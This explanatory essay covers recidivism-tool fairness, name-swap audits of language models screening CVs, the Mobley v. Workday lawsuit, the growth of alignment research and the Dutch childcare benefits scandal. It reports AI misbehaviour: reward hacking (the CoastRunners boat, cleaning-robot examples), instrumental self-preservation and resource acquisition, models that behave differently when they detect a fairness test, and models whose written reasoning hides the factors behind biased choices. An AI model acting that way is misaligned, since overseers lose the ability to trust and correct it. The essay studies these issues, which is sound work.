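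Ample evidence shows that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, where police choose whom to stop and search. Some researchers therefore prefer to test risk tools on violent crime, where police have less discretion. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether this solves the problem, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Within a state, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For assault and robbery, they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents with a long experience of discrimination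 may be less willing to cooperate.

The proxy can thus make the gap between Black and white defendants look larger or smaller than it is, depending on the crime and the place. This weakens any confident claim about the gap's true size, whether from ProPublica or Northpointe. One alternative is to train on new convictions, as *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* does to limit the bias in arrest data. Conviction data exclude people whom a court clears, but they normally also miss offenders whom police never arrest.

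The theorems would still hold if crime were measured better. A better measure might show that the base rates are closer together than they look, which would reduce the conflict, or that they are further apart.

### Would a simple rule or a human do better?

Some critics blamed the trouble on COMPAS's secret formula. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested how much the formula added. They recruited 400 people online and gave each of them short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants, without stating their race. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A basic statistical model with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS with all 137 inputs. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat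 Offenders?*, the two-input model was also about as biased as COMPAS.

The theorems give reason to expect that last result. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) found the same thing with short lists of if-then rules that anyone can read. The rules were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, and both had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants. Publishing the formula would let defendants challenge mistakes in it, which is a good reason to use a simple tool, but would not close the gap in false positive rates.

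Later results favoured algorithms more. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 people and got nearly the same result under the original conditions. They pointed out that those conditions had been unusually favourable to the volunteers, who saw only a handful of relevant facts and learned after each guess whether they were right. Judges get a thick file and may never find out whether they were right. In three other datasets, the algorithms predicted more accurately than people did. Without feedback, people's predictions of violent crime were right 60% of the time, compared with 89% for COMPAS.

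COMPAS's 89% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only 11% of those defendants were rearrested for violence. A tool that predicted that nobody would be rearrested for violence would also have been 89% accurate. Lin and colleagues' ranking test is more informative. They took a group in which 9% of people returned to prison, gave the volunteers fuller descriptions, and asked which half of the group was riskier. The volunteers' half contained 58% of those who returned, hardly better than chance, while the half picked by LSI-R, another widely used tool, contained 74%. So statistical tools can outperform untrained people, though the experiment did not include judges.

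Judges also do not always follow the scores. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses evidence from Virginia, where judges changed their sentencing when a risk tool was introduced but relied on it less over time. They also weighed factors other than risk, including a defendant's youth. Reducing bias in a score may therefore do little to reduce bias in sentences.

### Language models that read CVs

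Employers face a similar choice between kinds of fairness, but with less information. A court can find out whether a released defendant was arrested again, but a company never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Researchers avoid this problem with name-swap tests like those used on medical cases. They give a model the same CV twice, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. Because the two applicants have identical qualifications, the test does not depend on base rates.

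Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran such a test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job advertisements. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" to inviting an applicant to a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released by OpenAI in 2023, selected applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points an earlier experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. Among the 13 models from 2024 or later, none significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

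Gao and colleagues think that developers first overcorrected for bias when training their models, then came closer to neutral. This is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models were trained.

Other studies found bias in different directions, even among models of similar age. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) cites a large 2025 experiment in which models gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men with comparable qualifications. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes one test in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and another in which ChatGPT echoed the masculine wording of advertisements in male-dominated fields. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models favoured women for hiring but recommended paying them less. The quality of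 the CV can also matter. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with and without names, and found that one model rated a weak CV lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or white name, while another rated strong CVs higher when they had any of these names.

How researchers ask the question may be part of the explanation. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) put 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any racial difference they measured. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 CVs and likewise found little or no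 bias by name, including for Indian surnames associated with caste, but the order of two CVs significantly affected which one the model chose.

Models also detect when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran's study gave models several identical applications with different names, the models described the task as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they ranked the applicants equal every time. A model that treats applicants equally in a test might not do so in real hiring. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among CVs of varying quality. The models rarely mentioned a test in this version, and the researchers still found no racial preference in hiring large enough to matter by the standard they had set.

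### Attempts at repair

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took models that showed little bias in simple hiring tests and added details that a real employer might include in the prompt. These were a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black candidates and women. Four different instructions not to discriminate failed to prevent this. Removing names would not have been enough either, since models could infer race from membership of a college's alumni network. The models' written reasoning contained neutral-sounding justifications that did not mention race or gender.

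These results are hard to reconcile with the later studies that found almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks tested older models, but Vohra and Ravikiran deliberately used minimal instructions, so their findings do not show that newer models would stay neutral in a realistic setting.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they altered the models' internal workings. As a model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers fed it invented cases about people of different races and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gave them a direction in the activations that corresponds to race. They did the same for gender. Whenever the model read a real CV, their software moved its activations along those directions to the midpoint between the groups, so that no applicant was represented as belonging to either group. The gap usually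 fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, and most of the models lost a little general ability.

An employer who rents a commercial model over the internet usually cannot use this method, because it requires changing the model's activations. The method also assumes that fairness means treating identical CVs identically. If one racial group has had worse schools and fewer internships, its members' CVs will differ, and a model that ignores race will still select a smaller proportion of them. An employer who wants to hire equal proportions from each group needs a different method, and that aim can conflict with treating identical CVs identically.

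### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California may establish who is legally responsible for such choices in the United States. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a supplier of personnel systems, and received only rejections. Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* recounts that one arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend and convinced him that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023. The timing suggests automation, but it does not show discrimination, since a computer can also reject people at night for lacking a required certificate.

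Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated on purpose but let Mobley pursue a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. In July 2024 she also accepted that Workday might be liable as an "agent" of the employers who use its software. On 22 June 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), she allowed most of an amended complaint to go ahead. One surviving claim, about proxies, alleges that the software screens out people with gaps in their employment, who may have been ill or disabled.

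Workday denies the allegations and says its customers make the hiring decisions, but humans may have less control than that implies. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a simulated AI that preferred certain races, and followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, which Workday says could include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. Workday also argues that applicants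 reported the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

None of this establishes whether the software discriminates. The court has made no finding, and the name-swap studies tested general-purpose language models, not Workday's products. The data Workday handed over do not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse the age claim. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

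## Why did researchers turn to alignment between 2014 and 2020?

Alignment became a research subject through an argument about machines that nobody had yet built, unlike the disputes over court and hiring software, which concern systems that people already use. In November 2014 the online magazine Edge published a debate about the dangers of AI. In a short comment there, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, compared AI to the genie in the lamp, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

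### Russell's argument

One of Russell's two claims was that the goal people give a machine may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that powerful optimisation makes the mismatch worse. An objective usually covers only some of the things people care about, and a system that maximises it will often push the rest to extremes. Suppose an irrigation system has to maximise a farm's harvest. The farm grows 100 tonnes with half of the river's water and 101 tonnes with all of it. A farmer would leave half the water in the river, but the system takes it all for one more tonne because its objective doesn't include the river.

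His other claim was that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in operation and acquire resources, whatever its task. An irrigation system can't water crops after someone switches it off, so staying on serves its task even if it has no survival instinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had developed the same idea in *Superintelligence*, a book published earlier that year. Bostrom also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a machine far more intelligent than people might have the sole goal of making paper clips and use up everything else to make them.

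In another essay for Edge, Russell wrote that being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions. AI researchers had concentrated on methods for maximising a given goal and treated the choice of goal as someone else's job. Russell wanted the field to take responsibility for both, partly because household robots and self-driving cars, even without superintelligence, would soon need to share many human values.

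The Edge debate had opened with a talk by a sceptic, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that talk of machines taking over had become a kind of religion. He imagined someone inventing a cheap drone that can kill. In his view, it hardly matters whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system directs such drones, because the danger comes from the drones, which society has to control. This is a good argument about weapons, but it only partly answers Russell, who worried about systems that well-meaning people set to work on ordinary tasks with access to the internet.

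The worry predates Russell and Bostrom's work. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. The argument alone therefore does not explain why researchers took it up when they did.

### A letter that was easy to sign

In January 2015 many leading AI researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on risks from powerful technologies. Just over 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The total later passed 11,000. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who pioneered modern neural networks, and all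 three founders of DeepMind.

The letter made a modest call for research on making AI "robust and beneficial". It said that AI systems must do what people want and mentioned "potential pitfalls", but named no catastrophe. LeCun could therefore sign it and later become a prominent critic of warnings about AI catastrophe without contradicting himself. The signatures show that eminent researchers considered the subject respectable, but they don't show that those researchers shared Bostrom's fears.

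Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted a more specific accompanying document with the same title. They separated two questions that engineers ask about a product. Verification concerns "Did I build the system right?", meaning whether the system meets its specification. Validity concerns "Did I build the right system?", a test that the health-care algorithm would have failed. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible. It can keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt, so the specification should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof can rule out this sort of error, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

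The document also defended research on AI that might match or surpass human abilities. It compared this research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely, and did not claim that such AI was near. The comparison supports spending a modest amount on the research but doesn't establish how much.

Two years later the Future of Life Institute brought researchers and business leaders together at Asilomar in California. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected proposals, had small groups revise them, and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Agreement was high partly because this method removed anything contentious. Under one principle, "value alignment", designers should ensure that highly autonomous systems have goals and behaviour that match human values. The institute's *Asilomar AI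 Principles* (2017) lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers among those who signed.

Even people who signed had doubts. Dan Weld of the University of Washington accepted a principle against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities, but was bothered by its implication that superhuman AI might come soon. He worried much more about job losses and terrorists using AI. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the 2015 letter, objected in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that people's values conflict and the principles do not explain how to balance them. The COMPAS dispute had shown the year before how hard it can be to balance conflicting values. Following the principles was also voluntary.

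### Five problems for a cleaning robot

The letter and the principles gave machine-learning researchers few specific problems to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described five, using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The six researchers, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about "accidents", cases in which a system designed for one purpose produces harmful results that its designers did not intend.

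**Side effects.** A robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. Its designers could penalise breaking vases, but an office contains too many fragile things to list. A general penalty for changing the room seems better, but if the robot compares the room with how it looked at the start, it will also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The comparison could instead be with how the room would have looked had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always safe, for instance when the robot is already carrying a heavy box. Researchers later tested such ideas in small simulated worlds. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one where an agent must cross a room without changing it irreversibly. General penalties for side effects have not become a standard part of training chatbots.

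**Reward hacking.** A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can shut its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, bleach use normally rises with the amount of cleaning, so it might seem a fair measure of work, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers had seen the problem in earlier experiments. In one, an automated search for a circuit that could keep time produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer.

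**Scalable oversight.** The office's owner might want a result that would still please her after hours of inspection. Nobody can inspect every practice run that closely, so training has to rely on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible. The research question is how to combine a few careful checks with many quick ones. This has since become a central problem for language models, which can produce more text and code than people can check.

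**Safe exploration** is the problem of learning by trial and error without trying dangerous actions. A robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. The problem is most serious for machines that learn in the physical world. Language models mostly avoid it in pre-training, when they learn from existing text, but face it when they learn by acting.

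Distribution shift occurs when a system faces conditions that differ from those it was trained on. Behaviour learned in an office, for example, may be dangerous in a factory. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to detect unfamiliar conditions instead of failing without warning. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is now a substantial research area of its own.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" probably did more than any other paper to make safety acceptable in mainstream machine learning, and its approach suggests why. It set superintelligence aside because extreme scenarios can lead to needlessly speculative discussion. It tied each problem to methods the field already used and proposed experiments that a doctoral student could start at once, such as having an agent move a block around randomly placed vases. It also answered the objection that a bad objective is just one designer's mistake, arguing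 that many bad objectives share a few causes that researchers can study, such as goals that sensors can observe only in part.

There is no direct measure of how many researchers changed their minds because of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the 2015 letter had already made the subject somewhat more respectable. The paper's imaginary robot was also a limited example. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real cases to look for what the original paper's categories leave out.

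### The boat that never finished the race

Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gave a better illustration than the robot, this time from a real system. It describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. But players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

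DeepMind (2020) later explained the failure in terms of *reward shaping*, the practice of giving an agent small rewards along the way because a single reward at the finish is hard to learn from. Shaping can change which behaviour scores best, but there is a way to prevent this. The designer gives every position a value Φ, such as the distance already covered, and on each move pays the agent the change in that value:

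extra reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

The simplest case is an agent that values later rewards as much as immediate ones. If the boat earns 10 points for every 100 metres it moves forward along the course and loses 10 for every 100 metres it moves back, a full circle earns nothing, because the boat ends where it began. Three reappearing targets worth 10 points each would instead earn it 30 points on every circle, for as long as the game lasts. Russell and two colleagues had published the mathematics behind this in 1999, so the theory was already known when the boat showed how easily competent people can choose a bad proxy that looks reasonable.

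The remedy also requires someone to know what counts as progress. This is easy in a race but much harder in a conversation, where reward hacking remains unsolved.

### Letting people judge

Another approach is to avoid writing down the goal at all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind, trained agents on people's judgements of which behaviour they liked better. The method repeats three steps:

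1. The agent acts in a game or a simulated body, and the software picks out pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer, and the agent trains to earn a high predicted score.

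The reward predictor turns scores into probabilities. If it gives clip A a total score of *a* and clip B a total of *b*, then

probability that a person prefers A = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If they choose B instead, training lowers A's score and raises B's. Chess ratings also use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

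People had to judge less than 1% of what the agents did, and usually needed three to five seconds per comparison. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although nobody knew how to write a reward for one. Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep giving feedback while the agent learned, because otherwise it could exploit weaknesses in the reward predictor, which is only a proxy for what people want.

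This line of work had a larger practical effect than any other from the period. Developers now train chatbots with descendants of the method, in which people rate written answers instead of video clips. Chatbots can also learn to exploit their raters' mistakes.

Russell preferred machines designed to be uncertain about what people want. In 2016 he and his Berkeley colleagues analysed this as a game between a person and a robot that the person can switch off. Suppose a robot is considering a plan that has a 60% chance of being worth 40 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −40. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 40 = 8. If it lets her switch it off, and she knows whether the plan is good or bad for her, she will stop it when the plan is bad, and the expected value rises to 0.6 × 40 = 24. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch alone,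 even though nobody programmed it to obey.

The result holds only if the robot is uncertain whether the plan is good and the owner judges well. A robot that is certain the plan is good gains nothing by waiting for permission. If the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth 0.36 × 40 − 0.16 × 40 = 8, the same as acting alone, and if she errs more often, the robot does better by ignoring her. Russell made uncertainty about human preferences the centre of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The idea has influenced a good deal of theory, but developers have not built the leading chatbots around it.

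### Fairness research grew up separately

Over the same years, another group of researchers studied machines that treat people unjustly. They held their first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at the NeurIPS conference in December 2014, a month after Russell's comment on Edge. A separate annual conference on the subject, now called FAccT, began in February 2018.

*Gender Shades*, a paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru at that first conference, tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Every product was right at least 87% of the time overall, but the error rate for darker-skinned women reached 34.7%, while for lighter-skinned men it was never above 0.8%. A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed this. A follow-up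 audit in 2019 found that all three companies had released versions with much lower error rates for darker-skinned women. The products were biased, but they were not misaligned in the way the boat was, since they did the right task but did it badly for some groups.

The two groups knew of each other but mostly worked separately. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on fairness, but set it aside as a different class of problem. Brian Christian tried to connect the two groups' work in his book *The Alignment Problem* (2020). The book opens with a language system that had learned stereotypes about men's and women's jobs, then turns to COMPAS and the boat race, and presents all three as cases of machines learning something other than what people meant to teach them. Later chapters cover fairness, the pneumonia model, and Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about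 what people want.

Research on AI safety and AI ethics remained largely separate. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics, which includes fairness, and only 609 as a mix of the two. By their measure, 83% of collaborations between authors stayed within one community, compared with around 50% if two groups of about the same size chose partners at random.

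### How many researchers took part?

The broadest counts of AI safety research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, and that the yearly number grew by 315%. Those articles made up only about 2% of all AI research, which more than doubled over the same years, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. For 2018 to 2023, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives about 45,000 articles, again around 2%.

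In its latest data, which cover 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author. These are 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly a tenth of all AI research. These figures imply that safety makes up close to 3% of AI research. Part of the rise from 2% may come from changes to ETO's database.

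ETO defines safety very broadly, including gender bias, fairness and attacks on training data. These figures therefore cover both communities and cannot show how many people worked on alignment.

A narrower count covers every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, counting fairness and general reliability separately from safety. In 2019, 9 of 2,701 papers (0.3%) were about safety. In 2020, 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) were. At ICLR and ICML in 2026, the figure was 999 of 11,979 (8.3%). The count misses a lot of early alignment work, including *Concrete Problems*, which circulated only as a preprint. Even so, these numbers suggest that a small specialty formed before 2020 and that the rest of the field paid attention later.

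### What moved them?

Visible failures explain the growth of fairness research much better than that of alignment research. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS in 2016 and *Gender Shades* in 2018 gave fairness researchers real systems to study and people with reason to complain, although the first fairness workshop came before either. Alignment researchers' examples were an imaginary robot and a boat in a video game. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing". Amodei and colleagues accepted that reward hacking might not occur, or might be easy to correct, in the fairly simple systems of 2016, but they were concerned about what would happen as systems improved.

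Most of the new money came after researchers had changed their minds. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams that July. Most of it came from Elon Musk, who had pledged $10 million, saying he did so because leading researchers had signed the letter. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000. Nearly 300 teams had applied, so the grants probably attracted some people to the field, but only some of the winning projects were about alignment. Others dealt with weapons, economics and explaining AI decisions. Jobs probably mattered more than grants, because OpenAI, founded in December 2015, and DeepMind paid people to work on safety full-time and gave them the computers to run experiments.

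A few prominent people shaped the subject. Russell wrote the Edge comment, helped draft the document behind the 2015 letter and led the work on uncertain machines. Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt signed the letter as graduate students and co-wrote *Concrete Problems* the next year. When Christiano and colleagues explained in 2017 why people were worried about misalignment, they cited Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems*. These links show a small network in which ideas spread quickly. They are weaker evidence that the network changed people's minds, because people who already shared a worry would also have found one another and signed the same letter.

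Rapid progress best explains the timing. Wiener's warning had been in print for 54 years when Russell repeated it, and America's main AI society had set up a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2008, but neither had much effect on what most researchers did. By 2014 the technology had changed. Neural networks had become much better at recognising images in 2012, and soon afterwards DeepMind's agents learned to play Atari games and then beat a champion at Go. *Concrete Problems* gave three reasons for acting at that point: learning by trial and error was working better, agents were operating in more complex settings, and systems were beginning to act with less human supervision.

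Progress in machine learning can't be the whole explanation, since nearly everyone in the field saw the same results and few changed subject. It does fit the later growth in safety research, which was still only 1.0% of conference papers in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reached 4.2% in 2024. But by then companies were also using alignment methods to build commercial products. Someone might write a paper on learning from human ratings because they fear a catastrophe or because they want a more helpful chatbot, and counting titles and abstracts doesn't distinguish these motives.

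## Is bias a safety problem?

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues treated fairness as a different kind of problem from the accidents they wanted to prevent, and researchers still disagree about whether they were right. The answer matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, a field's boundaries influence who works with whom, which research people take seriously and whom politicians consult as experts.

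The case for treating bias as a safety problem has four steps:

1. AI safety means preventing serious harm that nobody intended.
2. Biased or misspecified systems cause such harm.
3. They cause it through the same gap between objective and intention that alignment researchers study.
4. The same methods and duties should therefore apply, such as testing before release, monitoring in use and the power to switch a system off.

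The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a useful test of each step because a fraud-detection model contributed to severe harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which pays parents a childcare allowance, introduced a model that gave applications a risk score. The scores helped decide which parents a civil servant would check. According to a Politico article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, the authority chose the criteria itself and treated dual nationality and low income as signs of risk. DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty International's finding that the model used Dutch citizenship as a yes-or-no input and gave non-citizens higher risk scores.

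The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed every application from 2014 and 2018. The authority had been up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks or enforcement as parents of Dutch descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

Officials then punished families on suspicion alone. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, most of them from low-income families. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 also criticised a rule that made parents repay the whole allowance if they had failed to pay or document a small part of their childcare costs. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

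The model was not the only cause. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that the authority sent Chermaine Leysner a letter in 2012 ordering her to repay her allowance back to 2008. The model went into use a year later, so it can't be why officials first pursued her.

### Does safety cover every kind of serious harm?

Some definitions of AI safety are broad enough to include bias. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for example, defines safety as avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions. The Dutch scandal fits this definition because the authority meant to catch cheats but ruined honest parents.

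Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a similar definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think many safety researchers would accept this if asked, but find that the field often uses a narrower definition, mainly concerned with catastrophes that future systems might cause. They judge a definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common, and whether using it would help reduce harm. The second test makes their conclusion a recommendation about how to use the word, which depends on which harms are likely. Someone who expects AI to cause human extinction could apply the same test and decide that a narrower field would prevent more harm. The choice of definition may also affect opinion polls, and researchers in one survey were given bias as an example of safety research to test the effect on their answers.

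Even the broad definition leaves out some of what fairness researchers care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that justice for victims, the legitimacy of those in power and people's ability to challenge a decision are not only about reducing harm. For example, a Dutch parent told to repay her allowance had a right to know why, even if knowing would not have saved her any money.

Another approach is to look at what safety researchers study. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the research databases Web of Science and Scopus, up to 1 November 2023, for papers that combined a term for AI with a form of "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by tracing work connected to 11 influential papers. After screening titles and abstracts and then reading full texts,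 they kept 383 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. Noisy data and unusual inputs formed the largest group, followed by a lack of monitoring and then misspecification. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers that directly discussed existential risk.

The review is good evidence that safety research deals with much more than extinction, but weaker evidence that safety includes fairness. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mention bias in their discussion, but it is not one of the eight types. Their method also influenced the result. They searched for "robust", which finds many papers on noisy data, and focused on peer-reviewed work, which leaves out most of the preprints and forum posts where alignment researchers share ideas. They also excluded papers about one narrow application, which would rule out many studies of bias in a particular court or hospital.

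### Scale and reversibility

People who want to keep the two problems separate often argue that they differ enormously in scale. Geoffrey Hinton has called the possibility of machines replacing humans as the most intelligent beings "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that other issues will cease to matter once everyone is extinct. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes both remarks to criticise them. The difference in scale is real, however, because extinction would leave nobody to compensate, while a government can at least compensate parents it has wrongly accused.

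If the risk of extinction is substantial, that is a strong reason to put more effort into preventing it, but it wouldn't justify excluding smaller harms from safety. Aviation safety covers turbulence that breaks one passenger's arm as well as crashes that kill everyone on board. The harm to Dutch families was also only partly reversible, since a refund cannot undo the years a child spent in poverty.

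The argument from scale also assumes that small harms stay small. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questions this assumption by distinguishing two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a very capable system suddenly causes human extinction or permanently cripples civilisation. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken economies, political institutions and trust, until society collapses under a shock it would otherwise have survived.

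Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040, in which several problems make each other harder to handle. Fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, mass surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

The story is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Kasirzadeh includes discrimination among AI's social risks, but says that not all social risks have existential implications. In the Dutch case, a failure in administering one benefit brought down a government, so local harm can spread widely. But parliament investigated, the country held elections and the state began to compensate victims. For bias to contribute to a collapse, such scandals would have to happen faster than institutions could deal with them, or damage the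 institutions that normally correct them.

### How much harm would a better objective have prevented?

The claim that bias and misalignment have the same cause fits the health-care algorithm well, because changing the label it was trained to predict removed most of its bias. But bias often comes from data and institutions. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to blame a badly stated objective, while ethics researchers point to social and technical systems that repeat historical inequalities on a larger scale.

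The Dutch model did have a questionable objective. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), it scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy, but officials were looking for fraud. A parent who misreads a form and a parent who invents a child both submit inaccurate applications. Training the model on proven fraud might have distinguished the two better, although proven cases would still reflect whom officials had chosen to investigate.

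The use of nationality is harder to describe as a gap between the model's objective and the authority's intention. The authority decided that foreign nationality was a sign of risk, and the model scored it that way. In this respect the model was aligned with the authority that built it but not with the parents it scored.

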